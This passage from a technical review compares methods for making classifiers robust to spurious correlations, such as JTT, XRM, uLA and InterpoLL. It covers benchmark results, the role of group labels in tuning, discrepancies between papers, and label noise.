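On all four, RNF is within 0.6 points of a method that has no step for finding the minority. Du and colleagues had already found that RNF keeps part of its improvement in fairness with random proxy labels. On these language tasks, most of RNF's benefit may come from combining features in general, and very little from the proxies.

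For larger models, Korakakis and colleagues compare InterpoLL only with ERM. InterpoLL outperforms ERM by 5.4 to 6.7 points on average across eight models, the largest being T5-3B, with about three billion parameters. Three of these models also appear in the Minimax experiments of Korakakis and Vlachos, which allows a rough comparison between InterpoLL and Minimax. Each cell gives the accuracy under Minimax, then under InterpoLL.

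| Learner | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 72.4 → 75.6 | 62.6 → 68.7 | 53.8 → 56.9 |
| BERT-large | 77.3 → 78.2 | 69.2 → 69.1 | 57.8 → 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.1 → 80.1 | 73.6 → 74.5 | 56.6 → 60.5 |
| XLNet-large | 78.6 → 81.6 | 76.2 → 78.2 | 62.9 → 59.7 |

InterpoLL leads by an average of 4.1 points with BERT-base but only 1.1 with the large models. Its clear lead in the main results may therefore be partly specific to BERT-base, although the Minimax figures for the large models come from 2023 and the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways. No one has published GroupDRO results for the large models on the same tests, so the share of the gap closed with those models is unknown.

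### Disagreement with earlier results

The baselines in the 2025 comparison often score differently than they did in earlier papers. Each cell in the next table gives the earlier figure, then the 2025 figure. The earlier Weak-learn figures are for the pure product of experts in *Learning from others' mistakes*. The earlier PoE and Conf-reg figures are the published results that Korakakis and Vlachos collected.

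| Method | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 → 62.4 | 55.1 → 55.9 | 36.0 → 33.8 |
| Minimax | 72.8 → 72.4 | 62.5 → 62.6 | 53.7 → 53.8 |
| Weak-learn | 68.8 → 71.8 | 60.0 → 62.1 | – |
| PoE | 66.3 → 69.7 | 66.2 → 61.9 | – |
| Conf-reg | 69.1 → 71.9 | 60.5 → 62.4 | 40.0 → 52.7 |

Minimax hardly changes, which is unsurprising because two of the three researchers had developed it. Weak-learn improves on both tests. It also scores 83.8% on MNLI, up from the original 81.4% with the pure product and 83.3% with the mixed loss. A change of loss can't explain this, because neither original version does as well on MNLI or HANS. Conf-reg gains 12.7 points on PAWS without scoring lower on QQP.

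On FEVER-Symmetric, by contrast, PoE's original result of 66.2% is higher than GroupDRO's 64.1% in 2025. If PoE had repeated that result, it would have been the strongest on this test of the five methods that use prior information, and the best of the four label-free methods would have trailed PoE by 3.4 points instead of leading it by 0.9.

In an outside check on Weak-learn, Jeon and colleagues report 67.9% on HANS, 65.7% on FEVER-Symmetric and 46.4% on PAWS, compared with 53.2% on PAWS in the 2025 comparison. Their FEVER-Symmetric results are not directly comparable, since even ERM scores 63.1%. They also list Conf-reg at 66.2% on this test, while Korakakis and Vlachos list it at 60.5%, although both take the result from the same original paper and give the same in-distribution accuracy. This suggests that two versions of the test set are in use.

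Gains over ERM are safer to compare than raw scores. In the results of Jeon and colleagues, Weak-learn gains 5.5 points on HANS, 2.6 on FEVER-Symmetric and 12.9 on PAWS, an average of 7.0. That is 56% of GroupDRO's average gain of 12.5 in 2025, instead of 94%. This percentage is only a rough guide because it combines two set-ups, and GroupDRO might also have scored differently in the one Jeon and colleagues used. But it shows how much the estimate for Weak-learn depends on who ran the experiments.

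The same paper supports the broader finding that label-free methods can do well on these tests. To identify majority examples more reliably, Jeon and colleagues add to Weak-learn a small classifier for each class, which only decides whether an example belongs to that class. Their version scores 72.6% on HANS and 58.1% on PAWS, gains of 10.2 and 24.6 points over ERM, but it loses 1.8 points on MNLI and 4.2 on QQP. GroupDRO's gains on HANS and PAWS in 2025 were 10.1 and 19.1 points, but Jeon and colleagues did not run GroupDRO themselves. No independent group seems to have repeated the full comparison of all four methods with it.

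On CivilComments, the 2025 comparison reports minority-group accuracies for GroupDRO, JTT and CNC that are similar to the worst-group accuracies in the CNC paper, but the average accuracies differ. ERM averages 92.1% in the CNC paper and 85.2% in the 2025 comparison. CNC's average is 10.4 points below ERM's in the CNC paper but only 1.7 points below it in the 2025 comparison.

The choice of auxiliary model could explain some of the differences for PoE. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) reports that on FEVER, BERT-base was the best auxiliary against cues in the claim, while the much smaller BERT-tiny was best against cues in the evidence. Korakakis and colleagues do not say which auxiliary they used for PoE.

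They also don't report how they chose the settings of any baseline, or how much effort went into each. This is a serious omission, because in-distribution accuracy poorly predicts accuracy where the shortcut fails. Honda and colleagues point out that methods which need no description of the shortcut in training usually still rely on out-of-distribution data to choose their settings. As Jeon and colleagues note, most of these test sets come without validation data, so researchers may tune on the test set. A method benefits more from this if it has more settings or is tuned more.

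## Group labels used for tuning and model selection

JTT, CNC and some other methods train without group labels but use them on validation data to choose settings such as the number of epochs or the strength of weight decay. In the best-studied cases, this use of the labels matters more than the choice of training method.

### Two measures, two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during training. Suppose 95% of the validation examples are majority examples and accuracy develops as follows:

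| Epoch | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 94 | 70 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 96 | 64 | 94.4 |
| 6 | 98 | 40 | 95.1 |

Selecting the checkpoint by average accuracy gives epoch 6, and selecting it by worst-group accuracy gives epoch 2. The two checkpoints differ by 2.3 points in average accuracy and 30 points in worst-group accuracy.

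If the minority makes up a share $m$ of the data, a gain of $A$ points on the majority and a loss of $B$ points on the minority together raise average accuracy whenever $(1-m)A>mB$. At $m=0.05$, one extra point on the majority offsets a loss of up to 19 points on the minority. Average accuracy gives blond men in CelebA practically no protection, because they are under 1% of the training images and one extra point on everyone else would offset a loss of more than 100 points on them.

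Real training runs often follow the pattern in the table. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that the worst-group accuracy of GroupDRO and two resampling methods peaked early and then declined.

### Just Train Twice

JTT shows most clearly how much a label-free method can owe to tuning. It has four steps:

1. Train a model by ERM for $T$ epochs.
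2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong (the error set).
3. Repeat each of these examples $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times in the training data.
4. Train a new model by ERM on the enlarged data.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 50 of them from the minority, and the early model misclassifies 40 minority and 20 majority examples. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=20$, the enlarged data contain 810 minority and 1,330 majority examples, so the minority's share rises from 5% to 38%. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$, JTT is the same as ERM.

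If the early model is trained too briefly, it makes errors on all kinds of examples, and if it is trained too long, it memorizes its training data and the error set is nearly empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside this range. The best settings in their search also differed widely between datasets, with 60 epochs and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$ for Waterbirds, one epoch and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=50$ for CelebA, and two epochs and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=6$ for both MNLI and CivilComments.

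With settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MNLI and 95% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues then repeated the selection on Waterbirds and CelebA using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. They did the same for LfF and a method that minimizes the CVaR, both of which also train without group labels.

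| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When JTT is tuned by average accuracy instead of with group labels, its worst-group accuracy drops by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. This puts it below an ERM model tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Selecting by average accuracy tended to favor weaker regularization and longer training, and both make it easier for a network to memorize minority examples.

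JTT needs few labels. On CelebA, it scored 82.2% with a twentieth of the usual validation set (993 images). On Waterbirds, it still scored 86.9% with a tenth of the set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth (about 60 images). The original table's caption attributes this fall to CelebA, but it appears in the Waterbirds figures. If 23% of those 60 images show waterbirds, as in the training data, and half of those birds are on land, the smallest group has about seven images, and a single mistake changes its accuracy by 14 points.

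Knowing what to label is harder than labeling it, because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to know about the shortcut before they can define the groups.

JTT also keeps its error set fixed, whereas Minimax changes its weights at every step. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set during training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20, 86.8% every 30 and 88.6% every 50. They conclude that a fixed set is critical, but occasional updates did slightly better than none. Frequent updates lowered accuracy, perhaps because the highest-loss examples change from one update to the next.

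### JTT and CNC in the 2025 comparison

Korakakis and colleagues list JTT among the methods that require prior information about minority and majority examples, and CNC among those that don't. This division is inconsistent, because both methods use group labels in the same way. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CNC, group JTT with it. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) lists both as using group labels only for validation.

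If JTT were moved to the other group, both groups would average about 62.3% on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS. The grouping affects how to interpret the result, because a method classed as label-free may still have benefited from tuning with group labels.

The original experiments with the four methods differ in what guided their settings:

| Method | Important settings | What guided or tested them | Group labels |
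|---|---|---|---|
| CNC | regularization of the ERM model, predictions or clusters, temperature, $\lambda$, stopping time | worst-group accuracy on validation data | yes |
| RNF | confidence threshold $\gamma$ | fairness and accuracy on validation data | yes, the true sensitive attribute |
| Weak-learn | size of the small model | tests on MNLI and HANS; for transfer to other datasets, development data from each target | none on single examples, but HANS targets a known shortcut |
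| Minimax | length of the ERM stage, size of the auxiliary | tests on MNLI and HANS | none on single examples, but HANS targets a known shortcut |

CNC and RNF clearly depend on group labels for tuning. It is less clear whether Minimax and Weak-learn depend on similar information. Their papers report accuracy on HANS under several settings, but may not have used those results to choose the settings. Minimax's three epochs of ERM are within the range that did best on HANS. Choosing settings by HANS accuracy would help about as much as using group labels, because half of HANS consists of minority examples for one known shortcut.

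Utama and colleagues tuned without group labels, using only training data to set the sample size and training length of their auxiliary model. If tuning without these labels lowered CNC's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as much as it lowered JTT's, CNC would fall from 88.5% to about 64%, close to ERM's 62.6%. The real loss could be much smaller or larger, because the two methods use the ERM model's errors differently.

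### Simple data balancing

If group labels help mainly through tuning, they should also help ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on CelebA, Waterbirds, MNLI and CivilComments. They compared ERM, JTT and GroupDRO with four ways of balancing the data:

- Class resampling (RWY) draws examples so that each batch contains the classes in equal numbers on average.
- Class subsampling (SUBY) discards examples until all classes are as small as the smallest one.
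- Group resampling (RWG) and group subsampling (SUBG) do the same with groups, so they need group labels in training.

The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group validation accuracy. The last column shows how the average changes when they chose by average validation accuracy instead.

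| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change without validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −15.6 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | −19.7 |
| Class resampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | −13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | −24.4 |
| Group resampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −17.2 |
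| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −10.4 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −14.9 |

GroupDRO leads ERM by 7.0 points, but every method loses more than 10 points when models are selected without group labels. ERM with validation labels scores 73.5%, higher than any method in the table without them, including the three that use group labels in training. The best of those three, group subsampling, falls to 68.4%, and GroupDRO falls to 65.6%. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation first.

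JTT closes only 9% of the average gap here, compared with the 75% that Liu and colleagues report. JTT performs about the same on Waterbirds in both papers (85.6% and 86.7%), so the difference there comes from ERM, which rises from 72.6% to 85.5%. On CelebA, ERM rises from 47.2% to 79.7%. ERM probably improves because of the wider hyperparameter search here, since Liu and colleagues tried only three combinations of learning rate and regularization on each dataset.

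This casts doubt on the shares calculated from the CNC paper, which uses ERM scores of 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA. CNC's 88.5% and 88.8% would still beat the better-tuned ERM, but by 3 and 9 points instead of 26 and 41. However, other researchers have not reproduced such high ERM scores. Pezeshki and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the balancing paper, later reported 66.4% on Waterbirds and 55.1% on CelebA for ERM tuned with group labels. The ERM score from which the gap is measured is evidently much less certain than GroupDRO's score.

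Class resampling does better than JTT on average, though it uses no group labels in training and has no hyperparameters beyond those of ERM. This is possible because class imbalance and group imbalance overlap. In CelebA, for example, only 15% of the images show blond people, and the smallest group belongs to that class. Class subsampling does badly, probably because it discards most of the data and may leave very few minority examples.

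MNLI is the exception among the balancing results, with GroupDRO more than eight points ahead of every other method. MNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so class balancing changes almost nothing. Group subsampling cuts each of the six groups to 1,521 examples, leaving 9,126 of 206,175. This discards most of the data to remove a shortcut that seldom applies, since only about 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the negation words. GroupDRO can raise a group's weight without discarding any data.

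Subsampling is also less sensitive to its settings, so group labels are less necessary for choosing them. Without early stopping and with only weak weight decay, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while group resampling lost 12 and GroupDRO lost 10.3. Byrd and Lipton found that weights can lose their effect in long training. Removing examples, however, changes which data the network has to fit.

### Choosing by the worst class

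Criteria other than average accuracy also work without group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several such criteria in a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models and repeated the comparison with group labels available in training and validation, in validation only, or in neither.

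Without group labels, they select models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class does worst. For a number of trained models, they also checked how much worst-group accuracy each criterion loses compared with stopping at the best possible moment:

| Stop when this is highest on validation data | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
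| Accuracy averaged over classes | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| AUC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Average accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays whose classes are also imbalanced. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy loses 1.8 points on average, while selecting by average accuracy loses 15.0. In the full benchmark, selecting by worst-class accuracy without group labels in the validation data lost less than two points on average.

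The criterion works because minority examples are a larger part of their own class than of the whole dataset. If accuracy on blond men in CelebA falls by 30 points, average accuracy on data like the training set falls by about 0.3 points, and accuracy on the blond class falls by 1.7. That is still a weak signal, which is consistent with the comparatively large loss of 5.0 points on CelebA. The signal should be weaker still on MNLI, where only 2% of entailments contain a negation. Waterbirds is unusually easy because half the waterbirds in its validation set are on land, so a fall of 30 points on that group lowers accuracy on waterbirds by 15 points. Although the group labels are hidden during model selection, the people who built the validation set had already used them to balance it.

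The small average loss also hides poor results for the label-free methods in the benchmark. With no group labels at all, worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets averages 60.1% for JTT, 59.9% for ERM, 57.8% for CVaR and 52.9% for LfF. On CelebA, JTT scores 48.3%, well below ERM's 57.6%. GroupDRO with classes in place of groups reaches 64.5%, and DFR and a similar method, CRT, reach about 66%. The benchmark does not include Minimax, Weak-learn, CNC or RNF, so it doesn't show how well they would do under the same conditions. But it suggests that a label-free method should be compared with class balancing as well as with ERM.

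Yang and colleagues also warn against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone. On the datasets they examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive predictions were wrong. In a medical test, this could mean that more healthy patients are wrongly diagnosed.

### uLA: a self-supervised model as the source of groups

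Another solution is to infer the groups in the validation data as well. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, do this with a method called uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment). It begins with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from the training images without their labels, for example by recognizing two altered versions of the same image. Training then continues as follows:

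1. Freeze the pretrained network and fit a linear classifier on its features to predict the class.
2. Treat this classifier's prediction, $\hat{z}$, as a substitute for the shortcut feature.
3. Estimate from the training data how often each class $y$ occurs with each prediction $\hat{z}$.
4. Train the main model, starting from the pretrained network, with these frequencies added to its logits.

If $h(x)_y$ is the main model's logit for class $y$, the training prediction is

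$$p(y\mid x,\hat{z})\;\propto\;\exp\big(h(x)_y+\ln \hat{p}(y\mid\hat{z})\big)$$

This has the same form as the product of experts in Weak-learn, but the added term depends only on the class and the predicted shortcut. Suppose 90% of the images that the linear classifier labels "waterbird" are waterbirds. If the main model's logits are equal, a landbird with that prediction starts with a probability of 0.1 for its true class and a loss of 2.30, while a waterbird starts with 0.9 and a loss of 0.11. The main model can gain little by repeating the shortcut, so it has to learn what distinguishes the landbird. Developers drop the added term at test time.

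The linear classifier stays fixed, so it can also supply groups for the validation data. Developers use these groups to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Methods that train the biased model and the main model together have no fixed classifier to use this way.

Tsirigotis and colleagues report that uLA matches or outperforms methods that use true labels for validation, on both synthetic and real images. They also tested a harder case in which some groups have no training examples. The task is to recognize the shape of colored objects in photographs of a robotic arm holding them. The training data contain every shape and every color but only some of the combinations. Raising the weight of rare groups can't help here, because the missing groups have no examples to reweight. Most of the existing methods they tried did no better than ERM, and only uLA consistently beat it.

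### XRM: two networks that copy each other's mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues begin with the problem that it is hard to stop training the first model at the right time without group labels. In their Waterbirds experiment, an earlier method that relies on such a model reached 79% worst-group accuracy with exact early stopping and 68% without it.

Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), splits the training data at random into two halves and trains one network on each. For every example, the other network therefore makes a prediction without having trained on it, so it can't have memorized the label. If that prediction is wrong and confident, XRM may replace the example's label with the predicted class. For a predicted class with probability $p$ and $k$ classes, the chance of replacement is

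$$P(\text{replace})=\Big(p-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\frac{k}{k-1}$$

With two classes, this is 0 at $p=0.5$, 0.2 at $p=0.6$ and 0.9 at $p=0.95$. A landbird over water may thus get the label "waterbird" in the training data, which strengthens the association between that label and water and makes the same mistake more likely elsewhere. As a result, the two networks rely increasingly on the background.

To choose the settings of its two networks, XRM keeps the pair with the most labels that differ from the originals at the end of training. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. XRM then puts each training or validation example into one of two sets, depending on whether at least one network misclassifies it. Each combination of set and class forms a group. GroupDRO can use these groups as if they were true group labels, both to train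 and to choose its settings.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Where a method has no group labels, it uses classes instead.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM, no group labels | ERM, true groups for tuning | GroupDRO, no group labels | GroupDRO, true groups | GroupDRO, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
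| MNLI | 67.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Average | 64.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

XRM closes 99% of the average gap between ERM without group labels and training with true group labels. It does slightly better than the true labels on the two image datasets but closes only 76% of the gap on each of the language datasets. Its average accuracy on MNLI is also lower, at 75.8% compared with 80.6% for GroupDRO with true groups.

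On the language datasets, most of GroupDRO's advantage in this table comes from tuning. ERM tuned with true group labels comes within 1.4 points of GroupDRO on MNLI and slightly beats it on CivilComments. This finding is uncertain, because Idrissi and colleagues found that GroupDRO led ERM by 10.4 and 8.6 points when both had the same group information for tuning. It is still a reason to check, in any comparison on language data, whether ERM received the same tuning as the other methods.

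Pezeshki and colleagues' results table lists BAM, which uses no group labels, at 79.8%, only 0.6 points below XRM, yet their text names JTT, at 58.9%, as the next best method without such labels. BAM scores seven points higher than XRM on CivilComments and nine points lower on CelebA. XRM's clearest practical advantage is that it takes only about as long as one ordinary training run.

The inferred groups also work better with some training methods than with others. On CivilComments, group subsampling reached 44.6% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups, compared with 71.1% with the true groups. Subsampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest, so a badly inferred group may leave too little data.

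No method of this kind can work in every case, because the training data don't show which feature is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate this with two colored-digit tasks. In both training sets, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its color 85% of the time. The tasks differ only at test time, when color becomes unreliable in one and shape in the other. When color is the shortcut, XRM followed by GroupDRO scores 71% and ERM scores 37%. When shape is the shortcut, the same combination scores 57% and ERM scores 85%. XRM treats the feature a network learns fastest as the one to ignore, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether that is correct.

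## When a model's errors identify the minority

Without group labels, a method needs another sign that an example belongs to the minority. Minimax uses a high loss, Weak-learn a confident error by a small model, CNC a prediction that differs from the class, and RNF low confidence in the true label. All four assume that a model that has learned the shortcut does worse where the shortcut fails. The sign is unreliable if the model gets minority examples right or gets other examples wrong for unrelated reasons.

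### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of minority examples that a method selects, and precision is the share of selected examples that belong to the minority. If a method selects 200 of 1,000 examples, including 45 of the 50 minority examples, its recall is 90% and its precision is 22.5%. Selecting every example gives 100% recall, so recall alone doesn't show how well a method identifies the minority.

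Korakakis and colleagues measured recall for four auxiliary models on MNLI, FEVER, QQP and CivilComments. It ranged from 92.7%, for a strongly regularized BERT-base on QQP, to 97.1%, for TinyBERT on FEVER. TinyBERT had the highest recall on all four datasets, though never by more than about two points over the lowest. They don't report precision, but it follows from other quantities:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{minority's share of the data}}{\text{share of the data selected}}$$

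In the Weak-learn experiments, TinyBERT got about a third of MNLI wrong. If its error rate was similar here, its recall of 95.1% implies a precision of about 2.9 times the minority's share of MNLI. Precision would be about 14% if the minority made up 5% of MNLI, and would reach 50% only if the minority made up about 17%.

Low precision isn't always harmful. If InterpoLL mistakes a majority example for a minority one, it mixes two majority examples of the same class, which changes little. Giving extra weight to a difficult majority example may help the model learn the task. Selecting a mislabeled example does more harm.

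### Mislabeled examples

A model that has learned the right class for an example has a high loss on it if the recorded label is wrong. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that selecting examples by loss therefore picks up mislabeled examples along with the minority.

Suppose 1,000 photographs show cows and camels, 50 of them are minority examples, and a random 5% of the labels are wrong. About 48 of the wrong labels fall on majority examples and 2 on minority examples. An auxiliary model that always follows the background disagrees with the labels of the 48 correctly labeled minority photographs, but also with those of the 48 mislabeled majority ones. It has found every correctly labeled minority example, yet half of the 96 selected photographs have the wrong label. (It misses the two mislabeled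 minority examples. A cow on sand with the label "camel" looks like a majority example.)

If JTT then repeats each selected photograph 20 times, the share of wrong labels in the training data rises from 5% to 34%. The problem is worse for smaller minorities. If the minority were 1% of the data and the noise stayed the same, only 16% of the selected examples would be correctly labeled minority examples.

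The small auxiliary network in Minimax offers little protection against wrong labels because it can't distinguish a high-word-overlap entailment mislabeled "contradiction" from a real contradiction with high overlap. In CNC, a cow on grass mislabeled "camel" becomes a positive for camels on sand, so training pulls together two images that share neither animal nor background. CNC's test with noisy predictions doesn't cover this case because it left the class labels intact.

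Korakakis and colleagues tested the effect of noise directly by adding 5% synthetic label noise to the training data. The first column of figures gives ERM's results without added noise, and the other columns give results with it.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM, no added noise | ERM | GroupDRO | JTT | Minimax | RNF | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9 | 41.8 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 35.1 | 38.3 | 64.8 |
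| HANS | 62.4 | 38.1 | 34.7 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 63.9 |
| CivilComments, average | 85.2 | 44.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments, minority | 63.5 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 61.3 |

So little noise can't explain such large falls in accuracy. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the correct label is still by far the most common one for any kind of input. Even if the noise did as much harm as changing a random 5% of ERM's predictions to another class, accuracy on MNLI would fall only from 84.9% to about 81%.

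The HANS results are even harder to explain. Guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, but all methods except InterpoLL score between 33% and 38%. They also average below 50% on CivilComments, another two-class task, so reversing all their answers would raise their scores. Random noise shouldn't cause such systematic errors. A mistake in the experiment, such as far more noise than intended, seems more likely, but the paper doesn't discuss the size of the fall.

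No one seems to have published a replication of the 2025 test, but there is a related result in *ZIN*. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on digit shapes with 25% of the labels wrong in both training and test data. A perfect model would score 75% on such labels, and theirs scored 72.1%. If the test errors are random, it recognized about 94% of the shapes correctly. The tasks differ, but the noise was five times as high as in the 2025 test and did a small fraction of the damage. Until someone repeats the 2025 test, its result is poor evidence either that Minimax is more sensitive to noise than ERM or that InterpoLL is more resistant.

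*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) uses the model's uncertainty instead of its loss to identify the minority. Uncertainty depends on the prediction alone, so a wrong label doesn't raise it directly. But a model may confidently call a cow on sand a camel, so this works only if the conflict between animal and background lowers the model's confidence.

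Another approach corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors before retraining the last layer. According to Jo and colleagues, this works well when noise is evenly spread and the first model has learned from clean data. It works less well when the noise affects all of training, and worst when the errors are concentrated in the minority. In that case the overall noise rate can look harmless, since wrong labels on a fifth of a 50-example minority affect only 1% of a dataset of 1,000.

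Their own method, POTER, doesn't use a model's errors at all:

1. Build a reference set from validation examples with group labels, mostly from minority groups.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to redistribute the weight of the training examples over the reference examples. The cost of moving weight between two examples is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network.
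3. From the solution, compute for each training example a score $f_i$, which indicates how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
4. Train once by ERM with weights proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.

At $\tau=1$, an example with a score 2 lower gets 7.4 times the weight. Jo and colleagues report that POTER clearly beats earlier methods on noisy data, including when the noise is concentrated in the minority. However, POTER counts as a group-labelled method because it uses group labels to set the training weights. It needs only a small labelled set, but the class labels on the validation data must be correct.

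### The model has to learn the shortcut first

High losses identify the minority only if the model learns the shortcut before the task. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the data, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ measure the strengths of the shortcut and the task feature. The condition is

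$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the share of examples where the shortcut is right minus the share where it is wrong. The shortcut has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the task feature at $\alpha=0.95$, but twice as strong at $\alpha=0.75$ and five times as strong at $\alpha=0.6$.

If the condition holds, there is a period at the start of training when every majority example has a loss below $\ln 2$ and every minority example has a loss above it, so a threshold at $\ln 2$ would separate the two groups. The loss here is computed from the model's output averaged over random starting points, and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, is the loss of a model that gives two classes equal probability. The proof covers very wide networks and a simplified kind of data, and it doesn't establish how long the period lasts. In an experiment on Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi found that a network's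 response to the background developed much faster than its response to the bird.

The same result means early losses contain little information about how hard the actual task is for each example. Fazla and Hashemi tested this with EL2N, a common difficulty score based on the size of a model's prediction errors. They trained ERM models on 10% of each of four image datasets, choosing the examples in different ways.

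| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Lowest EL2N scores | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Choosing the hardest examples works far better than chance on the first two datasets and far worse on the other two. Fazla and Hashemi attribute the failures to a score that combines the difficulty of the shortcut with that of the task. The size of the minority may matter too. If it makes up 5% of the data, as in Waterbirds, a selection of 10% can include all of it and an equal number of majority examples. If it makes up 10% or more, the selection may contain almost no majority examples. The shortcut then predicts the wrong label for nearly every selected example, and a model can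 learn this reversed shortcut just as easily.

Their own method scores each example with two models. The first is a biased model trained with more weight on easy examples. The second is trained on the sum of its own logits and the first model's log-probabilities, as in Weak-learn. An example's average loss under the first model measures how badly the shortcut fits it, and its average loss under the second measures how hard the task itself is. The method selects mainly examples with a high loss under the first model and fills any remaining places using the loss under the second. On Waterbirds, ERM trained on the selected tenth of the data reached 91.9%, similar to the 91.4% that Fazla and Hashemi list for GroupDRO.

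They also looked at pairs of Waterbirds images with similar features in a trained ResNet-50 and in CLIP, a pretrained image model. The paired images mostly shared a background, even when the birds looked quite different. This could be a problem for POTER, which might give a high weight to an image of a landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird", because it has the same background as the waterbirds on land in the reference set.

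In the 2025 comparison, Korakakis and colleagues also tested a weaker shortcut. They used the same kind of artificial prefix as in the Minimax experiments. The prefix gives the correct label with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise.

| $p$ | ERM, accuracy (%) | InterpoLL, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| 0.6 | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| 0.8 | 55.9 | 72.9 |

They conclude that InterpoLL remains effective when models are less likely to learn the shortcut early, but their results show this only for $p=0.6$ and above. At $p=0.4$, the prefix already lowers ERM's accuracy by almost ten points compared with ordinary MNLI, and InterpoLL recovers none of the loss. A shortcut can evidently lower accuracy even when it is too weak for an auxiliary model's errors to reveal it.

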